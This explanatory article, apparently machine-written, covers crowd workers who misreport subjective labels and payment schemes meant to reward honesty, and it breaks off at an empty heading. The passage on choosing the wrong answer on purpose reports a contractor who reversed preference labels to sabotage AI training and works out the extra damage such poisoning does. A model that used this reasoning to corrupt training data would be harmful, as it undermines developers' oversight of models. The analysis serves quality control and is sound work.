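# Misreporting of subjective labels by crowd workers, and payment schemes meant to make honesty pay

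## Subjective labels and why they are hard to check

In crowd labelling, a person or company, called the requester, pays many people, usually strangers hired through an online platform, to attach short judgements to pieces of data. A worker on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk sees a photograph, a web page or a comment and picks an answer from a list. Single answers are unreliable, so requesters often show the same item to several workers and combine their answers, as *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2016) describes.

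A label is subjective when there is no agreed correct answer to check it against. Examples include whether a comment is offensive and which of two search pages is more useful. Other judgements, such as whether a photograph contains a tree, do have a right answer.

Companies buy subjective labels in bulk. Social networks and advertisers pay workers to label abusive posts and unsuitable websites, and the labels are then used to train automatic filters. Google has more than 10,000 "search quality raters", who compare the current search engine's results with those of a proposed new version. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023. Product and restaurant ratings are also hard to check, and raters receive little or no pay. Google's Local Guides programme began awarding points for star ratings in 2015, and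 *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) noted that the points rewarded quantity but not quality.

Developers of AI models buy preference comparisons, in which a worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer then trains the model towards the kind of answer that workers pick. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs it gives to workers from data platforms. One supplier of such work, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model companies, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor's workers include lawyers, doctors and writers, so the crowd is no longer only anonymous, low-paid workers. But even when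 a lawyer chooses between two competent answers, there is no recorded correct answer to check the choice against.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a three-step scale from objective to subjective. The most objective tasks deal with "manifest content", such as how often a name occurs in a document. Next is "latent pattern content", which guidelines can define well, although some items stay ambiguous, such as an unclear photograph. The most subjective is "latent projective content", where workers have to draw on their own background and beliefs, for instance to decide whether a remark is sexist. Two workers may disagree about sexism only because their backgrounds or beliefs differ, whereas if they disagree about a word count, at least one of them has miscounted.

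Stricter instructions can lead coders to agree with one another on labels that few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll retell a warning from research on television, in which a team at UCLA pursued agreement between its coders so single-mindedly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Four ways to get the same odd label

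A worker's private signal is what the worker perceives or thinks of the item, and only the worker knows it. The report is the label the worker submits. If three of ten workers find a comment offensive, there are three "offensive" signals, no matter how many of the ten report "offensive".

Suppose nine workers label a comment "not offensive" and one labels it "offensive". The tenth worker may honestly disagree, having read the comment and taken offence. Or the worker may have made an honest error, perhaps by missing the sarcasm or by taking the instructions to cover any swear word. The worker may also have been careless and clicked without reading, and so have no private signal. Or the worker may have read the comment, taken no offence, and lied by reporting "offensive", perhaps to get its author banned.

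In both honest disagreement and honest error, workers report their private signal. Carelessness and lying produce misreports, which are reports that differ from the worker's private signal or that the worker gives without forming one. An accidental click is strictly a misreport too, though an innocent one. A well-designed payment can give workers a reason to read the comment and report what they think of it. It cannot correct a sincere misreading, and it should not discourage workers from reporting a sincere minority opinion.

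Theorists of such payments usually model carelessness explicitly. In the model of Shnayder and colleagues, a worker either makes an effort they would rather avoid and receives a signal, or makes no effort and receives none. They also assume that workers care about the labels only because the labels affect their pay. This leaves out workers with an outside stake, such as the liar who wants the author banned.

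### What a requester can learn from reports alone

A small invented example, used from here on, makes the difficulty concrete. Half of all comments are mild and half are harsh. Of all workers, 5% find a mild comment offensive and 30% find a harsh one offensive. Nobody tells the requester which comments are which. Workers have only their own reaction to go on, and once the type of comment is fixed, one worker's reaction carries no information about another's. The share of honest judgements that come out "offensive" is then

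0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175, or 17.5%.

Even a harsh comment offends fewer than a third of workers, so a majority vote among many honest workers would label every comment inoffensive.

Two honest workers would agree on the same comment about 74% of the time. Both find it offensive with probability 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.30² = 0.046, and neither does with probability 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.70² = 0.696. The 74% figure is plausible, since *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports 76% agreement among workers on whether posts in the SBIC dataset were offensive.

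A worker who always clicks "not offensive" without reading anything matches a random honest colleague 82.5% of the time, more often than the honest colleagues match each other. A requester who ranked workers by agreement would put this worker at the top. Some honest people are very hard to offend, and their reports would be identical to the non-reader's, so no amount of this kind of data could tell them apart.

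Random clicking is easier to detect in principle. A worker who blindly clicks "offensive" on 17.5% of comments agrees with an honest colleague 71% of the time, while an honest worker does so 74% of the time. But if the requester can compare each label with only one colleague's, it would take roughly 800 comments for that gap to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

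Low agreement is thus poor evidence of bad work. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the comment example, kappa is only 0.11 even though every worker is honest. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists 0.27 for a well-known set of emotion labels and 0.46 for a set of hate speech labels. Either score could come from careless workers or from careful ones who interpret the text differently. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) examined offensive-language labels on tweets and attributed the disagreement mostly to real differences in interpretation. Rhetorical questions were a frequent cause. One asked whether the police officer would have been as violent had George Floyd been white.

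Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well requesters' usual filters work. They needed data that still included the work of known spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people rated the harmfulness of 350 items. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their own experience of crowd work. The datasets' compilers had marked 19 and 40 participants respectively as spammers, using attention checks and other evidence besides the labels. Fleisig and colleagues then applied three filters that use only the labels: average kappa; CrowdTruth, which scores workers by their agreement with others and allows for ambiguous items; and MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each worker gives the true label and how often they spam.

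Most spammers looked like everyone else. The few who stood out were less random than honest workers, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. The filters did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of workers, and on the Mechanical Turk survey no filter classified workers more accurately than removing nobody would have. Removals beyond about 5% pushed the average label away from that of the genuine participants, because the filters were removing people who disagreed. The "spammer" label was itself somebody's judgment, and some of those judgments may be wrong. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

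More information about the workers can help. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, criticise the standard models for counting every departure from the consensus as a mistake. Their own model also uses each worker's demographic group and allows each group its own correct label. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its estimates of workers' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulated spammers clicked at random, which most of the real spammers in the study by Fleisig and colleagues did not do. The model also still treats a worker's sincere disagreement with their own group as noise.

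### Paying for honesty without knowing the answer

A requester who cannot identify misreports afterwards can instead pay workers so that they do not want to misreport. Gold questions (test items with known answers) are one way to do this, but a truly subjective label has no known answer to test against. The other remedies require a few ideas from probability and game theory.

An expected payment is the average of the possible payments, weighted by how likely each one is. A 10-cent bonus that a worker has a 0.3 chance of getting is worth 3 cents in expectation. The theory assumes that workers choose whatever maximizes their expected payment minus the cost of their effort.

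An equilibrium is a situation in which no worker can do better by changing their own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Suppose the requester pays a flat 5 cents per comment and reading one takes 1 cent's worth of effort. A worker who reads nets 4 cents and one who clicks blindly nets 5, whatever the others do, so honest work is not an equilibrium. If reading took no effort, honesty would be an equilibrium, but lying would pay just as well.

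A proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states their real probabilities. Paying in proportion to the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened does not qualify. Take someone who knows that a comment is harsh and so believes that the next worker will find it offensive with probability 0.3. Stating 0.3 would earn 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 on average, while stating 0 would earn 0.70, so exaggeration pays. The quadratic rule corrects this. For a stated probability *y*, it pays

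2*y* − *y*² if the event happens, and 1 − *y*² if it does not.

With a true belief of 0.3, stating 0.3 now earns 0.79 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.75 and stating 0 earns 0.70. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *y* earns (*p* − *y*)² less on average than by stating *p*, so stating the true belief earns the most. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes) describes this rule and a logarithmic one, also proper, which pays ln(*y*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *y*) if it doesn't.

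A scoring rule needs an outcome to score a worker's report against. When no correct answer is available, the natural choice is another worker's report, which is usable because a worker's own opinion is evidence about what others think.

A prior is what someone believes before seeing the item. Suppose all workers know the percentages in the comment example, so they have a common prior. Before reading a comment, each expects a random colleague to find it offensive with probability 0.175. Updating means revising a belief based on evidence, which here is the worker's own reaction to the comment.

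Picture 1,000 honest judgements, 500 of them on mild comments and 500 on harsh ones. The mild comments yield 25 judgements of "offensive" and the harsh ones 150. A worker who takes offence therefore concludes that the comment is harsh with probability 150/175 = 0.857, and expects a random peer to agree with probability

0.857 × 0.30 + 0.143 × 0.05 = 0.264.

The other 825 judgements are "not offensive", and 350 of them concern harsh comments. A worker who takes no offence puts the chance that the comment is harsh at 350/825 = 0.424, and expects a peer to find it offensive with probability

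0.424 × 0.30 + 0.576 × 0.05 = 0.156.

| The worker's own reaction | Chance that a peer is offended | Chance that a peer is not offended |
|---|---|---|
| Has not read the comment yet | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| Offended | 0.264 | 0.736 |
| Not offended | 0.156 | 0.844 |

Offended workers know they are in the minority, since they expect almost three in four of their peers to see nothing wrong. But they think offence is more common than they did before reading, and more common than unoffended workers think it is. Most of the remedies rely on this effect, in which holding an opinion raises a person's estimate of how common it is, even when it stays a minority view.

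Witkowski and Parkes state this as a general result for questions with two answers. In their example, a customer buying a digital camera initially puts the probability that another buyer will be satisfied at 0.59. A good experience with the camera raises this to 0.76, and a bad one lowers it to 0.34. The result holds only if items differ in how people react to them and workers think more than one kind of item is possible. If every comment offended exactly 17.5% of people, a worker who took offence would learn nothing about how others would react.

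In the comment example, the two kinds of worker differ by only 0.108 in what they expect of a peer, and a payment based on one peer's reaction can rely only on that difference. Unlike simple agreement, which favours the most common label, such a payment can use the difference to favour a label that is more common than expected beforehand. This gives an honest minority something to gain from reporting what it thinks.

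## How workers misreport and how often

Requesters need a payment that rewards honesty only if workers would otherwise misreport. Whether they would depends on what they stand to gain, which a simple sum can represent:

net benefit = expected pay − effort − discomfort at lying + outside stake.

Expected pay allows for the risk that the requester rejects the work. Effort is the time and trouble the work takes, valued in money. Discomfort covers guilt and the fear of looking dishonest. The outside stake, such as a wish to see the comment's author banned, is probably zero for most workers on most items.

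In the earlier example of a flat 5 cents per comment and 1 cent's worth of effort to read it, an honest worker nets 4 cents. One who clicks blindly saves the effort, but feels some discomfort, worth *d* cents, and runs a risk *q* that the requester notices and withholds the 5 cents. Blind clicking then nets 5(1 − *q*) − *d*, so reading pays better when

5*q* + *d* > 1.

If the requester notices one blind click in ten, workers will read as long as their discomfort at clicking blindly is worth more than half a cent. If the requester notices more than one in five, even workers who feel no discomfort will read. But a requester can rarely show that a subjective label is wrong, so the detection rate *q* is usually small and most of the protection has to come from workers' discomfort, *d*. That can be enough, since workers on constant pay mostly reported honestly in an experiment by Gao and colleagues.

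The same calculation applies to other kinds of misreporting. Someone who owns no kayak can tick a box to get into a paid study for kayak owners, earning the whole fee for no effort. Someone who pastes comments into a chatbot replaces a cent's worth of reading with a fraction of a cent's worth of copying. A worker who has read the comment and taken no offence has already made the effort and earns the same 5 cents for either label, and so will report "offensive" only if the outside stake is worth more than the discomfort of misreporting.

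### How much lying bothers people

Economists usually measure willingness to lie with coins or dice. A participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The experimenter cannot tell whether any single report is true, but knows that honest reports would spread evenly over the six numbers.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) pooled 90 experiments of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Participants took only about 23% of the extra money they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, they earned 62 cents on average, compared with 50 cents if everyone had reported honestly. We can't tell from this share of the money how many people lied. A quarter of the participants might have claimed the top prize whatever their result, or a larger number might have exaggerated a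 little. Some certainly exaggerated a little, because in almost all the die experiments people also reported the second-highest number too often.

The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar barely changed the average report. This is hard to reconcile with the sum above if discomfort is a fixed number of cents, because a $50 prize would then outweigh it for nearly everyone. Either the discomfort grows with the prize, or people differ so much that a somewhat larger prize would tempt few more of them.

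Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find the source of the discomfort. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of the two possible outcomes. When the experimenters raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim looks less suspicious when the claimed outcome is common. In another experiment, participants exaggerated less when a computer recorded what they had drawn. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people dislike both lying and looking like liars. In their simplest successful model, a person who lies loses a fixed amount of utility, and anyone making a report loses more utility as the probability that an observer would think it false rises.

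The fear of looking like a liar does little to keep workers honest about subjective labels, because either label is plausible for almost any comment. Any remaining restraint has to come from the dislike of lying itself.

Crowd workers appear to misreport for money much as other people do. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* recounts that Suri, Goldstein and Mason (2011) had Mechanical Turk workers report die rolls for money, and that the workers misreported even when they had little to gain. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for every head they reported, on top of $1 for completing a survey. The workers reported 6.33 heads on average instead of the expected 5. They took about 27% of the extra money they could have gained by lying,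 close to the average in the pooled experiments. About 18% of them claimed ten heads out of ten, which an honest person would see roughly once in a thousand attempts.

Jacquemet and colleagues also timed the answers. They had asked 28 students to do the same task as fast as they could with a coin ready, and the fastest needed 27 seconds. Of the workers, 42.6% answered in under 30 seconds, so they almost certainly never flipped the coin ten times. Slower workers may have skipped the flipping too, so 42.6% is a minimum for the share who did.

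A second group of workers were first asked on screen to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and all but two agreed. Claims of ten heads were less common in this group than in the first (12.9% compared with 17.8%), but the share of impossibly fast answers was only slightly lower (about 40% compared with 42%), a difference that could be chance. Perhaps people who would feel bad about inventing a result don't feel they are lying when they skip the task and give a reasonable answer. If so, *d* is smaller for a worker who clicks without reading than for one who reads a comment and misstates their opinion of it.

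That would matter for labelling, where workers are mainly tempted to skip the work. In a coin experiment, participants earn more for reporting one particular answer, but workers paid a flat fee have no financial reason to prefer "offensive" to "not offensive".

### Answering without looking

The best-known measurement of careless labelling comes from Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*. They paid workers 5 cents for each Wikipedia article they rated on a seven-point scale for accuracy, neutrality, writing quality and structure. Wikipedia administrators had rated the same versions of the 14 articles in an earlier study. Workers also had to write what improvements each article needed, mainly so that the researchers could tell whether they had looked at it.

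Within two days, 58 workers supplied 210 ratings. They left 102 useless comments, which were empty ("None"), unconstructive ("well written"), or the same sentence pasted under every article. They finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute each, probably too fast to have read the article. Kittur and colleagues flagged 123 ratings (58.6%) as suspect for one or both of these reasons. The workers' average ratings correlated with the administrators' at 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With only 14 articles, a correlation that strong would turn up about 7% of the time even if the two groups' ratings were unrelated.

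The researchers then redesigned the task and kept the pay the same. Before giving an overall rating, workers now had to count the article's references, images and sections, and supply four to six keywords that summarised it. The researchers could check these answers, and they chose the questions so that answering them would teach workers enough about the article to judge it, and so that faking convincing answers would take as much effort as doing the work honestly.

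| | First version | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (workers) | 210 (58) | 277 (124) |
| Useless comments or summaries | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time per rating | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The fall in useless answers is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from asking a better question. A worker who read and liked an article and had no improvements to suggest could honestly have typed "None" in the first version, but not when asked for keywords. The rise in the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 14 articles the difference between 0.50 and 0.66 could easily be chance. Agreement with administrators is also an imperfect test of honesty, because an ordinary reader may sincerely enjoy an article that an experienced editor would mark down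 for its sourcing.

In the first version, eight of the 58 workers produced 90 of the 123 suspect ratings. A large share of the labels can therefore be worthless even when most workers are fairly conscientious, because people who do not read get through more items. In the redesigned task, workers averaged 2.2 ratings each, down from 3.6. Some of the improvement may have come from fast workers leaving for easier jobs, and some from those who stayed reading more carefully.

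Hourly pay for honest work also fell, from about $2 in the first version to about 73 cents in the second for a worker taking the median time. Kittur and colleagues had raised the effort needed to fake honest work without raising the reward for doing it.

Eickhoff and de Vries, in *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, found that the share of workers who cheat depends heavily on the task. In 2010 they ran two tasks on the labelling platforms Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. In the routine task, workers decided whether a web page was relevant to a search query. In the more unusual one, workers judged whether web pages were suitable for children of different ages and answered questions about guiding children's searches. Eickhoff and de Vries checked 2,000 submissions by hand and judged which workers had cheated, based on agreement with known answers and with other workers, completion time, and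 a trick question about whether the page was in a language other than English. By their count, 38% of workers cheated on the relevance task and 2% on the suitability task.

The more subjective job apparently attracted far fewer cheats. Eickhoff and de Vries say its novelty and the thought it required put off people in a hurry. Detection may also explain some of the gap, because two of their four signs of cheating depend on agreement, and honest people can differ about what suits a child of eight. They also noticed that a worker in the relevance task who called every page irrelevant would usually be right, much like the worker who calls every comment inoffensive.

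Workers cheated more when the task was repetitive. When they judged one page against ten queries in a row, 29% of them cheated. Giving them one query and ten different pages cut that share by 31%, and mixing both at random cut it by another 15%. Admitting only workers from developed countries reduced it by a further 71%, but the job then took almost a week instead of a few hours. Eickhoff and de Vries thought it better to design tasks that deter cheats than to exclude most of the world. Requiring workers to have had 99% of their past work accepted, instead of 95%, made hardly any difference. Many requesters accept everything and clean the data afterwards, so careless workers can have excellent records.

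The conditions of more recent AI work also push people towards shortcuts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for this time. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A union has an interest in reporting bad conditions, and its respondents may not be typical. But if the time allowed is shorter than a careful judgement takes, even a willing worker has to guess on some items or risk losing the job.

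Even conscientious people guess when the true answer is tedious to look up. In *Experiences Surveying the Crowd*, Marshall and Shipman asked Mechanical Turk workers how many Twitter followers they had and received a suspicious number of round figures, apparently because few workers opened Twitter to check. In a separate survey, workers gave thoughtful opinions on reusing other people's photographs. Across all six of their surveys, which ran until 2012, the researchers kept 1,252 of 1,377 participants (91%) after strict filtering. Kay (2025), who studied careless and invalid answers on the same platform, concluded that its data "simply cannot be trusted". The workforce may have changed between the studies, and an absorbing survey about photographs is a different task from a long psychological questionnaire. Neither finding applies easily to workers who label hundreds of comments in a day.

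### False claims of eligibility

Requesters often want labels from a particular group, such as women, older people or members of a religion. Workers who do not qualify can claim that they do. Researchers can sometimes catch this lie because it is about a fact, so the evidence on it is better than the evidence on misreported opinions.

In *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) asked about 1,100 Mechanical Turk workers about themselves in a series of surveys where no answer earned more than another. Later they offered the same people paid studies with entry requirements, such as owning a kayak, and asked the relevant question again. They counted people as impostors if they changed an earlier answer to one that let them in. For four of the studies, they also asked a control group whose answers had no effect on entry, to see how often people change their answers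 for innocent reasons.

| Requirement | Met it in the earlier survey | Paid participants who changed their answer to qualify | Changed their answer with nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | no control group |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | no control group |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
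| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

Judging by the control groups, most of the changes were almost certainly lies. The 83% figure is the share of impostors among the 146 people who completed the kayak study, which means about 121 impostors and 25 real owners. About 930 of the 1,000 people who had answered the original question owned no kayak, so the impostors were only 13% of the non-owners. Many of the other non-owners may never have seen the study, since only about a third of the real owners took part. If non-owners saw it as often as owners did, somewhat over a third of those who had the chance to lie did so.

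Lying is a bigger problem when a study recruits people with a rare trait, because even if only a modest share of those without the trait lie, they can outnumber the few who have it. In four Mechanical Turk studies, Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) found that most people answered the screening questions honestly, yet impostors could still make up most of the final sample. Some workers knew how to lie because the study stated its requirements. Others worked out the requirements after a study had turned them away, or guessed them from experience with similar studies.

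Impostors can also distort the answers that follow. In the pet food studies, Wessling and colleagues asked participants which brands they bought. Those who had falsely claimed to own a cat were more likely than real cat owners to name a national brand (94% compared with 84%), perhaps to seem knowledgeable. Impostors could distort subjective labels too. A model such as NUTMEG, which estimates a separate correct label for each demographic group, would count an impostor's opinion toward the wrong group. Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about personal characteristics in a separate, earlier survey, where workers do not know which answers will lead to paid work.

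Higher pay does not necessarily lead more people to lie. In a randomised experiment, researchers offered members of a survey panel money to complete a questionnaire. Some were paid only if they met a requirement about flu vaccination, while a control group was paid regardless. Based on comparisons with the control group, between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants in the various groups falsely claimed to qualify, according to Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center. The offers started at $5, and their size made no difference, as one of the researchers explains in CHIBE's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*. This agrees with the coin and dice experiments, where offering a reward mattered much more than its size. A requester who cuts pay to deter liars may therefore gain nothing and give workers even less reason to be careful.

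### Passing off a chatbot's answers

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to summarise texts, according to *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The estimate dates from the first year of widely available chatbots and concerns writing, where copying saves the most effort. It should not be applied to workers who choose between two labels, because opening a chatbot may take them longer than clicking.

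Copying is also much harder to detect in labels than in written text. As Zhang and colleagues point out, programs that detect AI writing look for patterns in wording, and a choice from a list contains no wording. A worker might also judge some items personally and let a chatbot answer the rest, so the worker's record would look partly human. A copied label is a misreport even if the worker would have agreed with it, because the worker never formed an opinion of the item.

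The damage depends on what the chatbot answers. In the example of the mild and harsh comments, even the harsh comment offends only 30% of people, so a chatbot that predicted the most common reaction would correctly answer "not offensive" every time. If 30% of workers copied it and the others stayed honest, the share of "offensive" labels would drop from 17.5% to 12.25%, because the minority of copiers who were offended would no longer report it.

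Chatbots have also weakened the checkable questions that Kittur and colleagues used as a defence. These questions worked because faking a believable answer took about as long as answering honestly. A worker can now paste an article into a chatbot and get keywords, a section count and a sensible comment within seconds. Adding such questions today may mostly create more work for honest workers.

Workers' use of AI to do their labelling seems to be common enough to worry the companies that pay for labels. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) quotes internal documents and three anonymous contractors who work on improving OpenAI's models. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that managers dismiss people for it all the time too. Another admitted to having used AI and showed Cox what appeared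 to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Two of the three worked for the labelling supplier Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts forbid using AI models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, but Cox doesn't say how many were dismissed, so the report can't be used to calculate a rate. Even a full count would miss anyone who escaped notice and might include some people who had done nothing wrong. According to one internal document, reviewers should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, and should not let contractors know what aroused suspicion. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, characteristic punctuation and very fast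 work. The first two clues exist only when contractors write something, such as a critique of an answer. When a contractor only picks the better of two answers, speed is the only clue left, and a cheat can hide it by waiting before clicking.

### Choosing the wrong answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had rated answers for several AI companies. This person was sometimes inattentive and chose at random, and at other times picked the worst answer to sabotage the model's training. In terms of the sum, harm to the model was an outside stake large enough to outweigh the discomfort. The contractor recalled feeling guilty about the work at first, which suggests that the balance can change over time.

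This is direct testimony of knowingly giving false preference labels, but it comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has checked it against the labels. Such workers probably exist, but the testimony doesn't show how many there are, or whether others have subtler aims, such as steering a model towards a particular opinion.

A deliberate wrong answer does more harm than a random one. Suppose 80% of honest workers prefer answer A to answer B. If one worker in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to

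0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77.

If that worker forms a preference and then reports the opposite, it falls to

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74.

The saboteur moves the result by six percentage points and the random clicker by three. Reversing a preference does exactly twice the damage of choosing at random, whatever the honest split. One saboteur among hundreds would still change very little, much as the contractor told Cox, but only if many people rate the same pair of answers. If the developer collects only one judgement per pair, every reversed choice goes into the training data unchanged.

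### Why nobody can count false opinions

None of these percentages measures how often workers lie about subjective labels. The ratings that Kittur and colleagues flagged were opinions about quality, but their 58.6% counts poor comments and hasty work, which are signs of carelessness. The 38% that Eickhoff and de Vries report is a judgement about who was cheating, on a task with largely accepted answers. The coin, dice and eligibility studies measure lying about facts. They are useful proxies because they show how people behave when a lie is profitable and hard to detect.

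A little algebra shows why researchers have to rely on proxies. Let *h* be the share of honest workers who find a comment offensive, *m* the share of workers who misreport, and *g* the share of misreporting workers who answer "offensive". The requester sees only the overall share of "offensive" labels, which is

(1 − *m*)*h* + *mg*.

In a coin-flip experiment, the experimenter knows that honest reports would be half heads, so any excess must come from misreports. A requester who asks whether a comment is offensive doesn't know *h*, the share of honest workers who would say yes, and is paying to find it out. If 12.25% of the labels are "offensive", it may be that 17.5% of people take offence and three workers in ten are copying a chatbot that never labels the comment offensive. It may also be that everyone is honest and only 12.25% take offence. More labels of the same kind would give a more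 precise estimate of the 12.25% without showing which explanation is right.

Asking the same people twice, as Wessling and colleagues did, works less well for opinions. If someone's reported age goes down between two surveys, at least one answer was false, but a person can honestly change their mind about whether a joke is offensive. Experimenters can also give each participant a private signal, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and compare it with the participant's report. They then know exactly who misreported, but judging a ball's colour takes no effort and participants have no feelings about it.

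A requester can get better evidence by dividing workers at random between two payment schemes. *h* should then be about the same in both groups, so a clear difference in their labels means that workers in at least one group are misreporting. In the flu vaccine experiment, the direction of the misreporting was obvious because only one answer earned the money. With subjective labels, the direction is often unclear. If workers label 17.5% of comments "offensive" under one scheme and 12.25% under the other, the first scheme may have led more workers to read the comments, or workers may have learned that it pays them to answer "offensive".

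## Test questions and bonuses for agreement

A requester who suspects misreporting needs something to compare each worker's labels with before deciding whom to pay. The cheapest options are answers the requester already has and answers from other workers, and most quality control in practice relies on one or the other.

### Gold questions

Requesters who use gold questions mix a few items with known answers into each batch at random places, without telling workers which they are. Workers may earn a bonus if they do well on these items, and may lose their pay or get no more work if they do badly. The checkable questions in the Wikipedia experiment by Kittur and colleagues served the same purpose, but workers could see which ones they were.

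Suppose a batch of 100 photographs includes ten gold ones, five with a tree and five without, and the bonus requires eight right answers out of ten. A worker who looks at each photograph and is right 95% of the time gets the bonus in 99% of batches. Someone who clicks at random gets it in about 5%, and someone who always clicks "tree" never gets it. Workers who click blindly were nearly undetectable before, but now they almost always lose the bonus.

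Requesters have to pay workers to answer gold questions, even though they already know the answers. Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, point out that gold questions also leak, because requesters give the same ones to many workers. A requester can save money by testing only a few randomly chosen workers, but then the reward or penalty has to be larger. Goel and Faltings compare this to public transport, where rare ticket checks deter fare dodgers only if the fine is high.

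### Double or Nothing

Workers who earn a fixed sum per item have a reason to guess when they are unsure. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, add an "I'm not sure" button and a payment that makes it worth using. The requester chooses a threshold *T*, and wants workers to answer only when they think their answer has a better than *T* chance of being right. The payment depends only on the gold questions:

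- If any answer to a gold question is wrong, the worker gets the minimum payment.
- Otherwise the worker gets minimum + (maximum − minimum) × *T*^*s*, where *s* is the number of gold questions skipped.

With three gold questions, a threshold of ½ and a reward range of zero to 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, but a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

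Workers should skip gold questions when they are unsure, because a wrong answer reduces their reward to zero. Suppose a worker's reward so far is *r*. Skipping the next gold question leaves it at *r*, while a right answer raises it to *r*/*T*. Answering with confidence *p* therefore gives an expected reward of *pr*/*T*, which is more than *r* exactly when *p* is greater than *T*. For a question with two options, *T* has to be above ½, since a worker always considers at least one option 50% likely or more. At *T* = 0.75, a worker who is 60% sure should skip, because answering would multiply the expected reward by 0.8.

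The rule looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule will do if the requester also wants to pay the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted gold question wrong. A worker whose confidence is exactly *T* must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so, whatever happens on the other questions,

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

If pay is counted as the amount above the minimum, someone who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest must earn zero. In the equation for one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side is therefore zero. Since pay can't be negative, both terms on the left must be zero too, so this person would earn nothing even by answering that question correctly. Repeating the step shows that one mistake always reduces the reward to zero, and the equation then fixes the pay for a right answer at 1/*T* times the pay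 for a skip.

The rule also pays little to people who click at random. With three two-option gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, they earn 10 cents on average. They would average 40 cents if the requester instead divided the 80 cents equally between the questions and paid for each right answer.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form and earned a fixed sum per right answer, 35 had the skip button and the new payment, and 35 had a version with several levels of confidence. Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they chose to answer. Skipping left fewer answers per question, but majority votes were still more accurate in most comparisons, often with half the errors or fewer, and the total cost was about the same. The first group had no skip button, so we can't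 tell how much of the improvement came from the payment rather than the button.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the journalist Varsha Bansal's investigation into the contractors who rate Google's AI answers. In December 2024, Google told contractors that they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise and should instead rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater said he got several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle, including one on astrophysics.

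### When the gold answer is an opinion

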